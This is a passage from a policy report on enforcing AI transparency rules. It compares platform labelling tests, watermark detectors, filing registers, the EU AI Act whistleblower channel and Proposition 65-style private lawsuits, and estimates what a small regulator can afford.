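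A similar test in March, for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
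| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

The tests used different files and the second test was small, so Instagram's jump may be partly due to the choice of tools. Repeating one test with the same files every few months would show progress more reliably.

A missing platform label doesn't prove a breach of Article 50, which puts the duty on the professional who publishes the deepfake. The Digital Services Act lists labelling as one way for large platforms to reduce risks but doesn't strictly require it.

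Testing with known AI files also does not cover the deepfakes that strangers post. To study those, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform label. This kind of check is much slower. Three experienced researchers often disagreed at first about what counted as a deepfake, and they probably missed the most convincing ones. They also had to scrape the posts, because the platforms' official data access for researchers leaves out AI labels.

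### Who can read the marks?

An inspector who can't read a company's watermark has to take the company's word that it exists. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Article 50 doesn't require companies to test their marks under a shared procedure, submit them to an independent audit, or make them readable through a tool they don't control.

A public detector helps find violations, and its absence is easy to see. California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers to offer one since 2 August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that journalists and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies and found none at seven of them. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image made by its own company's tool. An agency could send letters to those seven companies without receiving a complaint.

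Text is harder to check, because editing can erase a watermark made of word choices. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) propose a test with three possible results: the evidence supports a watermark, doesn't support one, or is inconclusive. The test sets separate limits on how often it may wrongly attribute a text to an AI system and how often it may wrongly clear a text. An agency that labeled every text "marked" or "unmarked" would accuse some companies on very weak evidence.

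### Registers and compulsory filings

A register can help officials find missing filings. If every developer of a certain size must file a document, an official can compare the list of developers with the list of filings and write to any developer that has not filed. New York's hiring law has no such register, and a company that published nothing might not have used the software the law covers.

A register of audits would solve that problem only if employers above a certain size also had to file a statement when they do *not* use a covered tool. An employer that filed neither an audit nor a statement would then be in violation, and an inspector could check a random sample of the statements for lies. The drawback is paperwork for thousands of employers with nothing to disclose.

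Even a huge register can be useless if its data is in the wrong form. In the Digital Services Act's public database of moderation decisions, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter for AI labels on the four platforms they studied. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown for "synthetic media", and 99.97% of those concerned content that Instagram had removed or demoted. The database therefore can't show how often platforms label AI content or fail to label it.

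### Reports from employees

Employees can know things that no outside test would reveal, such as how much weight an employer gives to a hiring score or what a developer's unpublished safety tests found. An employee's report could have helped settle the dispute over whether OpenAI's model had long-range autonomy.

The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it to report the developers of general-purpose models and certain AI systems, and can stay anonymous, which the office's ordinary complaint form does not allow. According to eucrim, whistleblowers should hear within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what the office has done.

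For the first eight months, however, EU law didn't automatically protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection began on 2 August 2026. AIWI, which advises whistleblowers, says they need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that their information was true, so they shouldn't lose their protection over an honest mistake.

According to AI CERTs, the Commission had published no figures on the tool's use by early 2026. AI CERTs says a similar channel under the EU's Digital Markets Act received 20 reports in 2024. A low number is less worrying here than in New York, because there are few large AI developers and one report with internal documents may be more useful than a thousand from viewers who suspect a deepfake. But without figures, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether employees trust the tool.

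California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at advanced AI developers. Their employers may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't cover a recruiter who knows that her company conceals its ranking software. In Europe, she would normally have to approach a national authority, because the AI Office's reporting tool covers only matters the Office itself oversees.

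### Private lawsuits and Proposition 65

A law can also let private individuals sue, which spares the agency much of the work of finding and prosecuting violations. California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) explains that penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, so a year without a required warning could in theory cost a company more than $900,000.

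Anyone acting in the public interest can sue, after giving the company and public prosecutors 60 days' notice. If the claim is about a missing warning, the notice must include a certificate stating that the sender has consulted an expert and believes the case has merit. If a prosecutor takes up the case, the private suit can't go ahead.

The law seems to have changed products. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes interviews with 32 business leaders, 78% of whom said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. The institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024) reports that people's levels of most of the listed chemicals studied fell after California listed them, both in the state and nationwide.

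Levels of some unlisted chemicals also fell, so other causes probably contributed. Companies also replaced some listed chemicals with similar ones. Levels of BPA, used in plastics and receipt paper, fell while levels of the similar BPS rose. Neither study separates the effect of private lawsuits from that of the warning duty or public enforcement. Money from Proposition 65 settlements helped pay for the exposure study.

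Private enforcers use the law heavily. About 40 enforcers filed 5,398 notices in 2024, an average of 135 each, according to the National Law Review. That total was the highest in any year since the law began. The chemical BPS became subject to penalties at the end of 2024 and accounted for nearly a fifth of the notices in 2025.

Enforcers who earn money from settlements don't always win much for the public. The California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) lists cases in which the attorney general objected. One settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee allowed mercury exposure to increase without any warning. In another, over gas from propane tanks, the warnings would never have reached consumers. The courts approved both settlements, and a third court approved legal fees that it had earlier said "appear to be excessive".

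California amended the law in September 2026, effective January 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 2577* (2026), a court will then have to find that a settlement benefits the public before approving it. If the attorney general objects to the legal fees and the court finds them unsupported, the court will approve the rest of the settlement and decide the fees separately. For a few common violations, such as missing warnings about cooked food in restaurants, an older provision lets a business avoid a private suit by correcting the violation within 14 days and paying a penalty of about $500.

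Companies may also respond to the threat of lawsuits by warning about everything, which makes each warning less useful. LexBlog reports that in 2025 a federal court barred the state and private enforcers from requiring warnings about acrylamide in food, because scientists disagree about the risk. A label that correctly says AI made a video should be easier to defend, since it states a fact.

California didn't extend private enforcement to its AI Transparency Act, which state authorities enforce, according to Morgan Lewis's *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If individuals could sue under the act, the seven companies without a public detector would have been obvious targets. Private suits would do less about hiring software, because a rejected applicant can't buy the employer's records the way a Proposition 65 enforcer can buy a product and send it to a laboratory.

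### What a small agency can afford

Suppose an authority has 2,000 staff hours a year and receives 1,450 complaints, 7% of them valid. If each complaint takes half an hour to read, reading them all takes 725 hours and points to about 100 violations, or roughly seven hours per violation before any investigation.

Testing 50 image generators at an hour each would take 50 hours. If 31 still lacked a detectable mark, as in 2025, the authority would average less than two hours of testing per suspected violation. It would need more time to prove the violations, but it would start with evidence its own staff had collected.

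Inspecting companies' internal systems takes far more time. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) compared two ways of checking a chatbot against the AI Act. An expert needed 72 hours, while the paper's software reduced the work to 18 hours and found the same eight problems. These are the developers' own results, and a regulator would first have to obtain the company's records. At those rates, the authority's remaining 1,225 hours would cover 17 inspections by hand or 68 with software. If one employer in ten were breaking the law, the authority would find about two violations by hand or seven with software, which works out to 720 or 180 hours per violation.

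Inspections take more hours per violation than complaints do, but complaints would probably never reveal those seven employers, each of which might be screening thousands of applicants. OSHA's inspections also reduced injuries for years afterwards, a benefit that a count of violations leaves out. If the authority chose the employers at random, it would also learn roughly how common the violation is.

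The authority would do best to start with the tests that need the fewest resources and to reserve a fixed number of hours for random inspections before the year's complaints arrive. Otherwise complaints will take up all its time, as they nearly have at Austria's data protection authority. Article 85 allows this, but an office required to handle every complaint would need a separate budget for inspections.
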